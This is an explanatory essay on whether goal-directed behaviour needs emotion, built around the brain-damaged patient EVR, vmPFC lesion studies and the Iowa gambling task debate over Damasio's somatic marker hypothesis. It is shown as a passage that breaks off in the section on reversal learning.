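# Does goal-directed behaviour require emotion? Evidence from patients with brain damage who still pursue goals

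## The claim that goals need emotion, and how brain damage could test it

Philosophers have long asked whether goal-directed behaviour requires emotion, and neurologists have had a way to test it since the nineteenth century. Strokes, tumours, infections and accidents sometimes damage parts of the brain involved in emotion while sparing memory, language and measured intelligence. If people need emotion to have goals, patients with such damage should have few or none.

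Popular accounts often report that people whose emotions are impaired by brain damage also lose the ability to set goals. In *The Happiness Hypothesis*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes patients who pass tests of reasoning but are "unable to make simple decisions or to set goals" (quoted in the blog post *A flaw in rationality*). The animal scientist Temple Grandin, quoted in pjeby's *Spock's Dirty Little Secret* (2009), claims more narrowly that people with damage to their emotional systems struggle to make any decision at all, and usually decide badly when they manage it. People who decide badly can still have goals. But pjeby, a writer on the rationality forum LessWrong, draws a much stronger conclusion from Grandin's remark, that "you can't have a purpose, without an emotion".

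### A dispute about breakfast cereal

The disagreement appears in brief in a LessWrong comment thread under DavidM's *Meditation, insight, and rationality. (Part 1 of 3)* (2011). The post recommended meditation as a way to stop the mind from generating craving and attachment, and some readers wondered what else they would lose. One wanted to keep desire and said it is separate from the emotions that motivate people. Another replied that desire is hardly different from preference and that neither can survive without emotion, so a person purged of emotions would be "indistinguishable from a computer in standby mode".

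A sceptic said that the theory that goals need emotion needed testing. The defender thought that cases of aboulia, a clinical loss of will or initiative, were in effect already a test, and quoted David Hume's line that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The sceptic replied that the clinical description of aboulia includes reduced emotional responsiveness, which is far from having no emotions. Most experts also distinguish aboulia from depression and from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. The sceptic suggested that people with aboulia might have emotions but lack any drive to show them.

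The sceptic had also heard that people with serious damage to their "emotional centers" cannot choose between near-identical things, such as breakfast cereals. But they get stuck while trying to choose, so they are evidently still trying to get cereal. They don't just stay in bed, or drop the errand as unimportant when it becomes difficult. The sceptic admitted not knowing how they came to be in the shop. Perhaps these people never start a shopping trip by themselves and someone hands them a list. Even then, the sceptic argued, a person in standby mode should take the list and go on sitting there.

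Someone asked whether following a list, or finding food when hungry, counts as forming a goal. A survival instinct might sit outside the emotional centres, and if so, some goals would survive damage to those centres. The sceptic considered this a question of semantics, and said that anyone who wants to exclude getting food when hungry from the definition of a goal has to say where they draw the line.

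The cereal example is weaker evidence than the sceptic needed. Nobody in the thread named a patient or a study. The closest well-documented case is probably Patient EVR, who could spend hours choosing a restaurant. People without brain damage also get stuck over cereal. In an essay published by the bookseller Powell's, a writer describes standing in a shop for several minutes, unable to choose between four kinds of Cheerios.

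The shopping list example counts against the defender only if the shopper set out for the shop unprompted. A person who shops only when told to would fit the comparison with a computer in standby mode fairly well, since the computer wakes when somebody presses a key. *Spock's Dirty Little Secret* predicts such a person. Its example of life without emotion is Kai, an undead assassin from a science-fiction series, who has no wishes or opinions of his own and mostly does as others ask.

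### The argument in steps

The defender's reasoning comes to this:

1. Minds are optimisers. That is, they are systems whose behaviour tends to bring about outcomes that rank high by some standard.
2. An optimiser needs a goal. The defender's comparison was with trying to program a computer without any goal for the program.
3. Goals need emotion, because having a goal means caring about some outcomes more than others.

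If goals need emotion, a person who lost all emotion would lose all goals and do very little. The sceptic accepted that minds optimise and that optimising requires a goal, and called only the link between goals and emotion untested. Evidence from brain damage bears most directly on that link.

Another commenter on *Meditation, insight, and rationality* disagreed that people are optimisers in any strong sense, and described humans as "time-averaged satisficers", where a satisficer settles for what is good enough. On this account, the brain continuously measures some quantity, such as blood sugar. When the measurement drops below a reference point, desire arises and the person acts to raise the quantity again. A thermostat works similarly. The account is only a sketch, but it describes how hunger could lead to action without an obvious role for conscious feeling, so anyone who thinks that goals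 need feeling has to say what it leaves out.

### Terms, with hunger as the example

Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as an emotion. The following definitions keep apart several things that ordinary speech runs together.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | An evaluative response to something, such as fear or joy, usually with bodily changes, a push towards some action and often a feeling | Dismay at an empty cupboard |
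| Feeling | The conscious experience of an emotion or bodily state, which may be absent when the response itself is present | Noticing the dismay, or the pang in the stomach |
| Appetite | A recurring bodily need | Hunger itself |
| Drive | Whatever turns a need or an expected reward into action, whether or not the person feels anything | What gets a hungry person out of the chair |
| Valuation | The process by which the brain ranks options as better or worse for the chooser | Ranking soup above a sandwich |
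| Goal-directed action | Action that someone chooses because they expect it to bring about an outcome they currently want | Walking to the kitchen for food, as opposed to opening the fridge out of habit after a large meal |

Many writers treat appetites and emotions as different kinds of motivation; the philosopher Michael Huemer, for instance, lists them separately in *Ethical Intuitionism*. If hunger is an emotion, a hungry patient's search for food is no evidence that people can pursue goals without emotion. If hunger is an appetite instead, the search may be evidence of this, but hungry people can also be irritable or excited about dinner, so an investigator would have to check that the patient no longer had those responses.

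Valuation is a bigger problem for the test than appetite. pjeby allows that an emotion can be unconscious and brief. A slight frown at an equation that looks wrong counts, and so does any momentary tag marking something as good or bad. With emotion defined so broadly, "no purpose without emotion" comes close to "no purpose without some ranking of outcomes", which hardly anyone would deny and no evidence from brain-damaged patients could refute. One commenter on *Spock's Dirty Little Secret* made a similar complaint about the essay's claim that people need emotion to pick out promising hypotheses, calling it either false or meaningless, depending on what "emotion" means.

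Readers of *Meditation, insight, and rationality* disagreed about whether a preference has to involve feelings. One defined a preference as a condition that makes a person feel good when the world satisfies it and bad when the world does not. Another objected that someone can like strawberry ice cream better than vanilla and still feel fine when there is only vanilla. The first reader replied that a person who was equally happy after eating either flavour would have no real preference. It seems right that a frustrated preference need not hurt, and also that the preference in this example follows expected pleasure. But ice cream is a favourable case for that view, because pleasure is most of the reason for eating it. The view is harder to apply to paying a gas bill, which people don't do for pleasure.

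### Four questions in one

The question of whether goals need emotion combines at least four questions, and evidence from a single patient might support a different answer to each. The first is whether a person needs emotion to form a goal, as when low energy or the thought of dinner leads to an aim to eat. The second is whether they need it to choose between means, such as soup or a sandwich. The third is whether they need it to start, by getting up, and the fourth is whether they need it to persist, by walking on to a second shop when the first is shut.

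The claims so far concern different items on this list. Haidt's patients supposedly cannot set goals, while Grandin's cannot choose. Aboulia is mainly a failure to start. The cereal shopper fails to choose but does not give up. The shopper may have had a shopping list, so nobody can tell who formed the goal or what started the trip. A passage that pjeby cites in support of the strong claim also concerns choice. According to the passage, emotional tags help a mind prioritise its "existing goals" efficiently, which requires the mind to have goals already.

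*Emotion*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, argues that any goal that lasts long enough will come into conflict with other goals, however neutral it seemed at the start. Somebody who defends a long project against competing interests is then likely to react emotionally to the conflict. If Minsky is right, long-term goals produce emotions, so healthy people would show plenty of emotion while pursuing them even if the pursuit did not depend on it. Watching healthy people therefore could not settle whether goals need emotion, which is a good reason to study people who have lost some or all of that emotion.

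### What a lesion can and cannot show

Researchers study the effects of a lesion, an area of damaged tissue, by comparing what the patient can do with what the same person could do before the damage, what healthy people can do and, ideally, what people with damage elsewhere in the brain can do. The inference is simplest when an ability survives the damage. If a patient has truly lost emotion and still pursues goals, then emotion is not necessary for pursuing goals, at least in that person at that time. One sound case would refute the claim that nobody can have goals without emotion.

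Losing emotion and goal-directed behaviour together proves less. Suppose a patient stops showing emotion and also stops cooking. The loss of emotion may have removed the goal of making dinner. But the lesion may instead have damaged two neighbouring systems, or cooking may be the more demanding task and so the first to suffer from any brain damage. Aboulia has this weakness as evidence that goals need emotion, and it is also unclear how much emotion people with aboulia lose.

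A double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another shows the reverse, gives neurologists stronger evidence. Language is the textbook example. Some people with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere understand speech fairly well but struggle to produce it, while some with damage further back speak fluently but understand little. If one task were simply harder, both groups would have more trouble with it, so the two abilities must rely on at least partly separate brain systems. For hunger, the corresponding pair would be one patient who enjoys food but never goes to get it, and another who goes to get food but takes no pleasure in it. Even a double dissociation leaves open how much the two systems influence each other in an undamaged brain.

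Real patients are messier than this, and four complications come up again and again.

Brain damage usually impairs emotion only partially. People with lesions of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the region most studied in this literature, tend to show less compassion, shame and guilt, but many also have poorly controlled anger and little tolerance for frustration. They still have emotions, so their goals are not evidence of what a person without emotion would do.

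Other brain regions may also take over some of the damaged region's function, or may have shared it before the damage. If an ability survives, the damaged tissue was not indispensable to it, but the function that researchers assign to that tissue may continue elsewhere. A patient who still pursues goals after an "emotional centre" is destroyed may have another region that produces emotion.

Some behaviour that looks goal-directed may be old habit. An adult who has shopped every Saturday for twenty years may go on doing so after an injury without wanting anything in particular from the shop. Experimenters can check for this by changing what the outcome is worth, for example by letting someone eat their fill of a food and then seeing whether they still work to get it. A person acting on a current goal will slow down instead of carrying on out of habit. Emotion might also be necessary for acquiring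 goals in childhood but not afterwards. Patients injured in childhood could help test this, but there are only a few reports of early vmPFC damage. The patients in these reports behave similarly to those injured later, but their problems are more severe and often include serious antisocial conduct.

The last complication is that other people can supply a patient's goals and prompts. Relatives cook at set hours, write lists and suggest a walk. Laboratory tests do this even more fully, since the experimenter tells the patient what to aim for and when to begin. A test score can therefore be excellent evidence of how a patient chooses between options but almost useless as evidence of whether the patient can form goals or get started. A record of what the patient does at home on an afternoon with nothing planned may be better evidence of those abilities.

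### Where the regions are

"Emotional centres" is a loose term for several brain structures with different functions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and above the eye sockets. It helps assign value to things and regulate emotion. Researchers draw its borders differently, and some studies use the label VMF for a similar area. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, helps the brain learn and signal that something is important, especially a threat. The vmPFC normally inhibits the amygdala, so a vmPFC lesion can make the amygdala more active.

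The insula is a patch of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. It receives signals from the heart, gut and other organs and is involved in taste, disgust and the awareness of bodily states. The anterior cingulate cortex is on the inner face of each hemisphere, curving around the front of the fibres that join the two halves. It helps to weigh whether an action is worth the effort. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that work in loops with the frontal lobes to select and start actions.

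The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, tracks the body's energy, water and temperature, and hunger and thirst depend heavily on it. The vmPFC sends signals to it, but a lesion can destroy much of the vmPFC and leave the hypothalamus intact. The guess in the LessWrong thread that a survival instinct might lie outside the emotional centres is therefore anatomically reasonable. Patients with vmPFC damage can be expected to keep getting hungry, but how much else they still want needs explaining.

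## Patient EVR, who could spend hours choosing a restaurant

The patient known as EVR was a successful accountant in his thirties, married with children, when he began having severe headaches and trouble concentrating. His work became careless, and colleagues had to finish or correct it. The cause was a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Meningiomas are usually benign, but this one had reached the size of a small orange and was pushing both frontal lobes upwards. Surgeons removed it when he was 35, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

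Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio published the case in 1985, when the changes in EVR's behaviour had lasted eight years. Damasio retold it for general readers in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he calls the patient Elliot.

Scans showed damage to the underside and inner face of both frontal lobes, including the vmPFC on both sides. The white matter in the core of the right frontal lobe was also gone, which disabled much of the right frontal cortex. The rest of the brain looked normal, including the basal ganglia and the temporal lobes, which contain the amygdala. EVR's damage therefore extended beyond the vmPFC but spared some regions involved in emotion.

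His intellect seemed untouched. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, report that two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance (non-verbal) IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, all on scales with an average of 100. Damasio expected him to fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but EVR completed all six rounds in 70 cards. One clinic concluded that his troubles were psychological and suited to psychotherapy, but the therapy did not help. He also received no disability payments until Damasio explained that his failures came from brain damage.

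### Life after the operation

EVR went back to work after three months. He needed prompting to get started in the morning and prepare for work, and once there he could not keep to a schedule. Damasio gives the example of sorting a client's papers. EVR understood the papers and knew how to sort them, but he might stop to read one and spend the whole day on it, or spend an afternoon considering whether to sort by date, size or relevance.

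Accounts differ on how he left the firm. Loring and Meador say he resigned to go into a building partnership with a former colleague the firm had fired. Damasio says his employers dismissed him after he ignored repeated advice, and that the business ventures came later. The partnership failed, he lost all his savings, and other employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him. He married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and soon divorced again.

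Through all this he went on wanting things and doing something about them:

| What he wanted | What he did about it |
|---|---|
| To eat out | Compared restaurants and drove to each one to see how busy it was |
| To buy small items | Studied the brands, the prices and the best way to buy |
| To run a business | Put all his savings into the building partnership despite warnings; later planned a luxury travel firm that would drive wealthy customers round the country in a motor home |
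| To have a partner | Remarried after his first divorce; after the second, considered marrying a woman 14 years older, whom he was also trying to talk into backing the travel firm |
| To keep his possessions | Refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans, five broken television sets and 15 cigarette lighters, among other things |

### Forming goals, starting and persisting

The businesses are the best evidence that EVR could still form goals. He might have eaten out from habit, or because his parents, with whom he now lived, suggested it. But his family and friends argued against the partnership, so the idea did not come from them, though it may have come from the former colleague. The travel firm looks like EVR's own idea, since driving rich people around in a motor home is unlikely to be a habit from his work as an accountant. Both businesses were poor ideas, but people can still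 have poor ideas as goals. Haidt's description of patients who cannot set goals does not fit him.

Damasio writes that EVR could no longer plan effectively for the next few hours, let alone the months and years ahead. This is a serious loss, but it affected his ability to work out how to reach a goal more than his ability to have one. A man who hopes to finance a travel firm by winning over a rich acquaintance has a goal and some idea of how to reach it, even if the plan is unlikely to work.

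He had trouble starting some activities but not others. He needed somebody to get him moving on a working day, yet he toured restaurants and invested in a partnership. Perhaps he no longer cared much about the job, or a dull routine needs more self-direction than an outing does. The published details don't show which, and they don't describe his days with nothing planned. Loring and Meador do mention that shaving and washing his hair could take up a whole day, which suggests that on some days he had more difficulty stopping than starting.

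EVR's persistence is harder to judge. He abandoned the job of sorting papers, but only because he spent so long reading one of them. Damasio describes him as irrational about the larger task and too thorough about the smaller ones inside it. He put in plenty of effort, though much of it went into the wrong part of the job. If emotion supplied the energy for goals, we would expect him to have run out of effort.

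### Restaurants, appointments and cereal

EVR was clearly worst at choosing between means. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the 1985 report on his attempts to eat out. He could spend hours discussing each restaurant's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management. He then drove to each one to see how busy it was, but still "could not finally decide which to choose". He studied small purchases in similar detail.

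EVR must have preferred going to some restaurant to going to none, or he would have stayed at home. He also still had standards for judging restaurants, since he wanted to know how busy they were. He failed at the last step, which was choosing one of several acceptable restaurants.

Damasio tells a similar story about an unnamed patient with vmPFC damage. The patient had driven to the laboratory on icy roads, calmly crossing a patch of ice where the driver in front had just braked in panic and gone into a ditch. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The patient took out his appointment book and spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and put the book away. Like EVR, he was pursuing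 a goal the whole time, in his case arranging another visit.

The cereal shopper from the LessWrong thread probably comes from these stories. The passage about EVR's shopping is the closest match, since cereal is a small purchase with many brands, and the restaurant passage is the next closest. Neither mentions cereal, but such details change easily in retelling. After hearing Damasio lecture, the journalist George Monbiot (1996) wrote in *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* that such patients can spend hours deciding which of two doors to go through. Johnson (2004), in *Thinking Faster*, retells the story of the appointment and then imagines a dinner guest without emotional guidance, who might spend 30 minutes working out whether to eat the last slice of cake. Someone could have added the cereal in the same way, though the story may come from another patient.

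If EVR is the source, the sceptic in that thread was right on the main point, since EVR was still trying to get dinner. It is also less likely in his case that someone else set the goal. A relative may have suggested going out, but EVR probably didn't need to be told to inspect the seating plan.

### Why he could not settle on an option

EVR did well on five tasks about social situations that Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, gave him in work the two men published in 1991. In one, a character has broken a spouse's flowerpot, and EVR had to think of ways to keep the spouse from getting angry. He thought of as many relevant ideas as the comparison group did. In another, a bank teller hands a customer too much money, and EVR had to describe what the customer would think and do. He considered the consequences of the customer's options more often than the comparison group did. He also did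 well at explaining how a newcomer might make friends in a neighbourhood, predicting from cartoons how social encounters would turn out, and reasoning about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, EVR smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio points out that only the dilemma about the drug required a decision, so EVR could do well on the other tasks without being able to decide anything. The tasks also specified the goals, such as calming the spouse or making friends, so his scores don't show whether he had goals of his own.

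EVR could sometimes make decisions in the laboratory. He gave sensible answers when Eslinger and Damasio asked whether he would steal if he was almost certain to get away with it, or what he would do with a company's stock after a given month's performance. Loring and Meador repeat his answer about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient because the patient had once had to eat human flesh to survive. EVR said that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat the patient, whatever the illness, and not to judge whether he should have treatment. He could more or less settle that case by applying a principle, but he got stuck choosing among several decent restaurants, where no principle settles the choice. This difference can't fully explain his difficulties, because he also rushed into a partnership that most people would have found easy to refuse.

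Damasio suspected that EVR's lack of emotion stopped him from giving different options different values and so made his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". But the restaurant example shows that he did value some options differently. Equal values alone would also not explain why a patient spent half an hour comparing two appointment dates, since someone with no preference can toss a coin. According to Damasio, most people would soon sense that they were wasting time and looking ridiculous, and would pick a date to end it. The patient accepted the second date as soon as somebody else picked it, so he probably did not mind which he got, but he lacked whatever normally makes people stop comparing.

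On this reading, people can have a goal without emotion, but emotion helps them keep the effort of choosing in proportion to what is at stake. This is an inference, because nobody measured whether the patient felt bored or embarrassed during that half hour. A person who had lost track of the larger task might behave the same way, and Damasio allowed that EVR might have a subtle defect of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Damasio later developed a theory that learned bodily signals mark options as good or bad, and that theory needs evidence beyond anecdotes.

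### How flat his emotions were

Damasio was slow to notice the problem with EVR's emotions, because EVR seemed merely reserved. Over many hours of conversation, Damasio never saw him sad, impatient or frustrated, even when the questions were repetitive. EVR described the collapse of his life like a spectator, and Damasio thought he found the story more painful than EVR did. Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel showed EVR pictures of burning houses, gory injuries and people about to drown. Afterwards EVR said that subjects that used to stir strong emotion in him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad.

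Despite this striking loss, EVR seems to have kept some emotion. He had a quiet sense of humour and occasionally got angry, though only for moments. He would drop his work for something he found more captivating, which sounds like interest, and he would not give up his broken fans. Damasio himself usually writes of reduced emotion, and he argues that the reduction made EVR decide badly, not that it left him without goals.

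EVR's remark about the pictures is also about what he felt, and Damasio's observations describe what EVR showed. EVR could have had brief evaluative responses that he neither noticed nor showed. If those count as emotions, as they do for pjeby, his case cannot refute the claim that goals need emotion. It is better evidence against the narrower claim that people need strong or normal feelings to have goals.

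Evidence from other patients is mixed on how much emotion vmPFC damage removes. Damasio told Johnson that his patients' emotions were "flattened", especially social ones such as shame and embarrassment. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews experiments in which such patients sweated less than other people while looking at disturbing pictures, and one in which they reported much less negative emotion than before. But in a later experiment, patients reported normal feelings when researchers put them in different moods, and they were more prone to negative emotion in general. Pleasure seems fairly well preserved. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with vmPFC damage gave normal ratings of pleasantness and had normal bodily responses when they won money in a gambling task.

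Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the location of the damage. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that patients who feel no regret after a losing gamble have damage extending sideways from the vmPFC into the cortex above the eye sockets. EVR's lesion also went beyond the vmPFC, particularly on the right, so his emotions may have been flatter than vmPFC damage alone would have made them.

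### How typical he is

Damasio called EVR an especially pure example of the condition, which makes him useful to study but also means he may not be typical. By 1994, Damasio's group had seen twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom had poor decision-making and flat emotion. Clean cases are still scarce. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* describes patient MJ, whose damage was confined to the vmPFC region on both sides, as extremely rare.

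Joseph Barrash and colleagues at the University of Iowa compared patients more systematically in *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (2000). They used a questionnaire in which someone who knows the patient well rates 30 traits as they were before the damage and as they are now. According to *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, relatives score each trait from one to seven, with three as the level of a typical adult. Four of the traits, including vanity and frugality, have no known link with brain damage, so a relative who reports large changes in those may be biased.

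Barrash and colleagues compared ratings of seven patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 14 with other prefrontal damage and 36 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. Indecisiveness, poor planning, apathy, blunted emotion, and lack of initiative and persistence were more common in the vmPFC group than in patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. EVR's indecision and need for prompting were therefore not unique to him. But the vmPFC group also tended to be irritable and easily frustrated, whereas EVR's temper was mild. The vmPFC group differed less clearly from patients with other prefrontal damage, and only on some traits, so part of the syndrome may come from prefrontal damage in general.

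All seven of Barrash's patients had both impaired goal-directed behaviour and dampened emotional experience. This is weak evidence that goals need emotion, because two abilities can be lost together without one depending on the other. A relative's rating of "lack of initiation and persistence" also does not distinguish someone who has stopped wanting things from someone who wants them but never acts to get them. Damasio was at Iowa too, so his twelve patients and Barrash's seven may well include some of the same people.

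Later studies using the same questionnaire make it less likely that these changes are a single defect. Barrash, Asp and colleagues (2011), in *Dimensions of personality disturbance after focal brain damage*, found that the ratings fall into distinct groups that relate to the vmPFC in different ways. Barrash, Stuss and colleagues (2018), in *"Frontal lobe syndrome"?*, identified subtypes of personality change that closely match the separate circuits in leading models of the frontal lobes. A patient might therefore be indecisive because of damage to one circuit and slow to start because of damage to another.

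EVR's hours of deliberation may be his least typical feature. Indecisiveness is common after vmPFC damage, but Messimeris and colleagues conclude from laboratory studies that most patients with this damage can still make decisions readily. But an experimenter who offers a patient two snacks has already narrowed the options and decided when to begin, and EVR had to do both for himself when he went out to eat.

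Patients with larger frontal injuries can lose and keep different abilities than EVR did. Damasio describes a New York stockbroker, known as patient A, whose tumour operation around 1930 removed much more of both frontal lobes than EVR's did. His emotions became shallow, and he stayed at home planning his return to work but never carried out even the simplest of his plans. He could apparently form a goal but not start on it, while EVR started on several but could not choose well among the ways to reach them.

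*Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage* (Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues) describes PG, a woman whose brain infection destroyed large parts of both frontal lobes and some of the temporal lobes. She swung between impulsiveness and apathy, and the only things the researchers saw her start on her own were attempts to get food and to play games. Her urge to eat had grown stronger since the illness, so her attempts to get food are better evidence about appetite than about goals in general, but the games are harder to explain by appetite.

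## The Iowa gambling task and the theory that bodily signals guide choice

Damasio explains the bad decisions of patients like EVR with the somatic marker hypothesis. "Somatic" means bodily, and the idea is that people choose well partly because their bodies react to options that resemble earlier good or bad experiences. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes the mechanism. Suppose someone lends money to a charming colleague and never gets it back:

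1. The loss causes a bodily state. The lender's stomach tightens and their heart speeds up.
2. The vmPFC stores a link between this kind of situation and this kind of state. Other parts of the cortex store the facts of what happened.
3. Later, another charming colleague proposes a business deal. The lender remembers the relevant facts and imagines how the deal might turn out. At about the same time, the vmPFC uses the stored link to bring back the bodily state, with help from regions such as the amygdala.
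4. The state marks the imagined outcome as bad, and the lender leans towards refusing before working through the figures. A pleasant history would have marked it as good.

The third step can happen in two ways. In what Damasio calls the "body loop", the stomach tightens and the brain senses it. In the "as if body loop", the vmPFC signals directly to the brain regions that represent the body, and these behave as though the stomach had tightened. Damasio suspects that adults mostly use the second route. Either way, the person may not notice anything, so a somatic marker can be an emotional response without a feeling.

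Markers let people reject or accept some options quickly, which leaves fewer to reason about. Without markers, Damasio writes, options "become virtually equalized", and the person has to compare them all by logic, which is slow and error-prone. This fits the hours EVR spent comparing restaurants. Damasio says random and impulsive choices are a related pattern, which would include EVR's rash business partnership. But if missing markers can make people either too slow or too hasty, almost any bad decision fits the theory, so anecdotes can't test it.

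The theory is about how well people choose, and it does not imply that people without markers have no goals. Damasio expects them to go on choosing by reasoning about outcomes, which they can do only if they already count some outcomes as better than others. Their options would therefore not all have equal value to them. *The role of emotion in decision-making* (2004), a review that supports the theory, also describes the damage as lowering the quality of patients' decisions in daily life.

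### Four decks of cards

EVR passed nearly every laboratory test he took, so Damasio's group needed one that he would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks that look the same. The experimenter tells the player to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance.

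| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gain |

The average value of a card is the win minus the chance of a penalty times the average penalty. For deck B this is 100 − (0.1 × 1,250), a loss of $25 per card. For deck D it is 50 − (0.1 × 250), a gain of $25. Deck A has the same average as B, and deck C has the same average as D. Someone who drew only from the bad decks, A and B, could expect to lose $2,500 over the whole game, which is more than the loan. Someone who drew 60 good cards and 40 bad ones could expect to finish about $500 ahead.

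Players can't do this calculation during the game because they don't know the payoffs. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they could not give the net gain or loss for each deck. Players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are better, as people often do when choosing a job or a business partner.

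The players were 44 healthy people, EVR, six other patients with vmPFC damage and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks and at first kept returning to A and B, probably because these pay more per card. They then moved towards C and D. The nine patients with other brain damage did about as well as the healthy group, although several had poor memories. EVR and the other vmPFC patients began in the same way but kept going back to A and B. EVR played again after a month, again a day later and once more after six months, but he never improved, unlike healthy players who repeated the game.

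The difference between the groups was large, but the researchers had picked vmPFC patients who were already known to make bad decisions. The result is therefore better evidence that the game detects this problem than that vmPFC damage usually causes it.

Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were too attracted to wins or indifferent to penalties. To test this, they reversed the game so that the penalties came immediately and the larger rewards came later. The patients now seemed swayed by the immediate penalties, which neither explanation predicts. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind, which they described as a "myopia" for the future.

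This may not explain their results in the original game. The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland pointed out that each penalty arrives on the same card as the win. A player who thought only about the next card would still do better with C or D, since a card from A or B is worth less on average. The patients must therefore have difficulty estimating what the next card is worth, or acting on the estimate.

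### Sweating before a risky card

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the skin can pick up small changes in arousal. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1996) reports these measurements from people playing the game. As the game went on, healthy players began to show a response in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The vmPFC patients showed no such response, but they reacted normally when they lost money. Damasio's group interpreted this as evidence that the patients lacked the somatic marker.

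These patients had therefore not lost all emotion. Their bodies still responded to a loss, and Damasio reports that they also responded normally to loud noises. This is consistent with the theory, because a startling noise can trigger a response through simpler pathways that bypass the cortex.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) went further in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, reporting that healthy players sweated before risky draws and chose better decks while they still had no hunch about which decks were risky. The study tested ten healthy players and six patients with vmPFC damage. The experimenters paused the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Healthy players typically had a hunch about the risky decks by about card 50 and could explain why they were risky by about card 80. Three of the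 ten healthy players never could explain the game, but they still chose well.

Some patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide healthy people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without those signals may not be enough to make good choices.

### How much players consciously know

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague. Players asked to say everything they know about a game may leave out guesses they are unsure of. So the researchers had 20 students answer the original questions as they played, and another 20 answer a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and said which one they would pick if they had to stick with it.

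Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically reliable parts of the 1997 result when they used the original questions. When they used the detailed questions, most students could identify one of the better decks from the first pause, at card 20. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give estimates that justified the choice. If anything, the students identified the better decks more reliably in their answers than in their play.

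"Better" here means better in that student's experience so far, which may differ from the long-run payoffs. Early in the game, the $100 decks are ahead, so a student who prefers deck B after five wins is choosing sensibly on the evidence. Maia and McClelland accept that the students may not have used their conscious knowledge when they chose. But they showed that it was available, so we can explain good play without assuming unconscious markers.

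Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the theory never depended on players being ignorant. It holds that emotional signals help people choose whether or not they know the facts, and whether or not they notice the signals. They also argued that if conscious knowledge were enough for good play and also caused the sweating, the patients who know which decks are bad would sweat and avoid those decks, but they do neither.

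A missing marker is only one possible explanation for the patients' bad choices. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might disconnect knowledge from both behaviour and bodily responses. In that case, knowledge would normally produce both good choices and sweating, and the absence of sweating would not cause the bad choices.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because conscious knowledge could have come first. Maia and McClelland (2005) reanalysed their data and found that at least 80% of their students knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were the good ones. They say there is no statistically significant evidence in the 1997 data that players sweated more before bad draws any earlier than card 50.

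Researchers also disagree about what the sweating indicates. The bad decks lose money on average, but their results also vary more, and players may simply sweat when more is at stake. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied more. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, and still preferred them. Damasio's group replied that the sweating might reflect a bad bodily state in the original game and a good one in the new version. If so, players would need some further signal to tell the two states apart, and nobody had measured one.

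### A reversal hidden in the deck order

Maia and McClelland describe deck B as giving nine $100 wins in a row before the first penalty of $1,250. After nine cards the player is $900 up. The tenth card pays another $100 but carries the penalty, leaving the player $250 down. To do well, players have to learn that a deck is good and then change their minds. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and they can test it without a gambling game.

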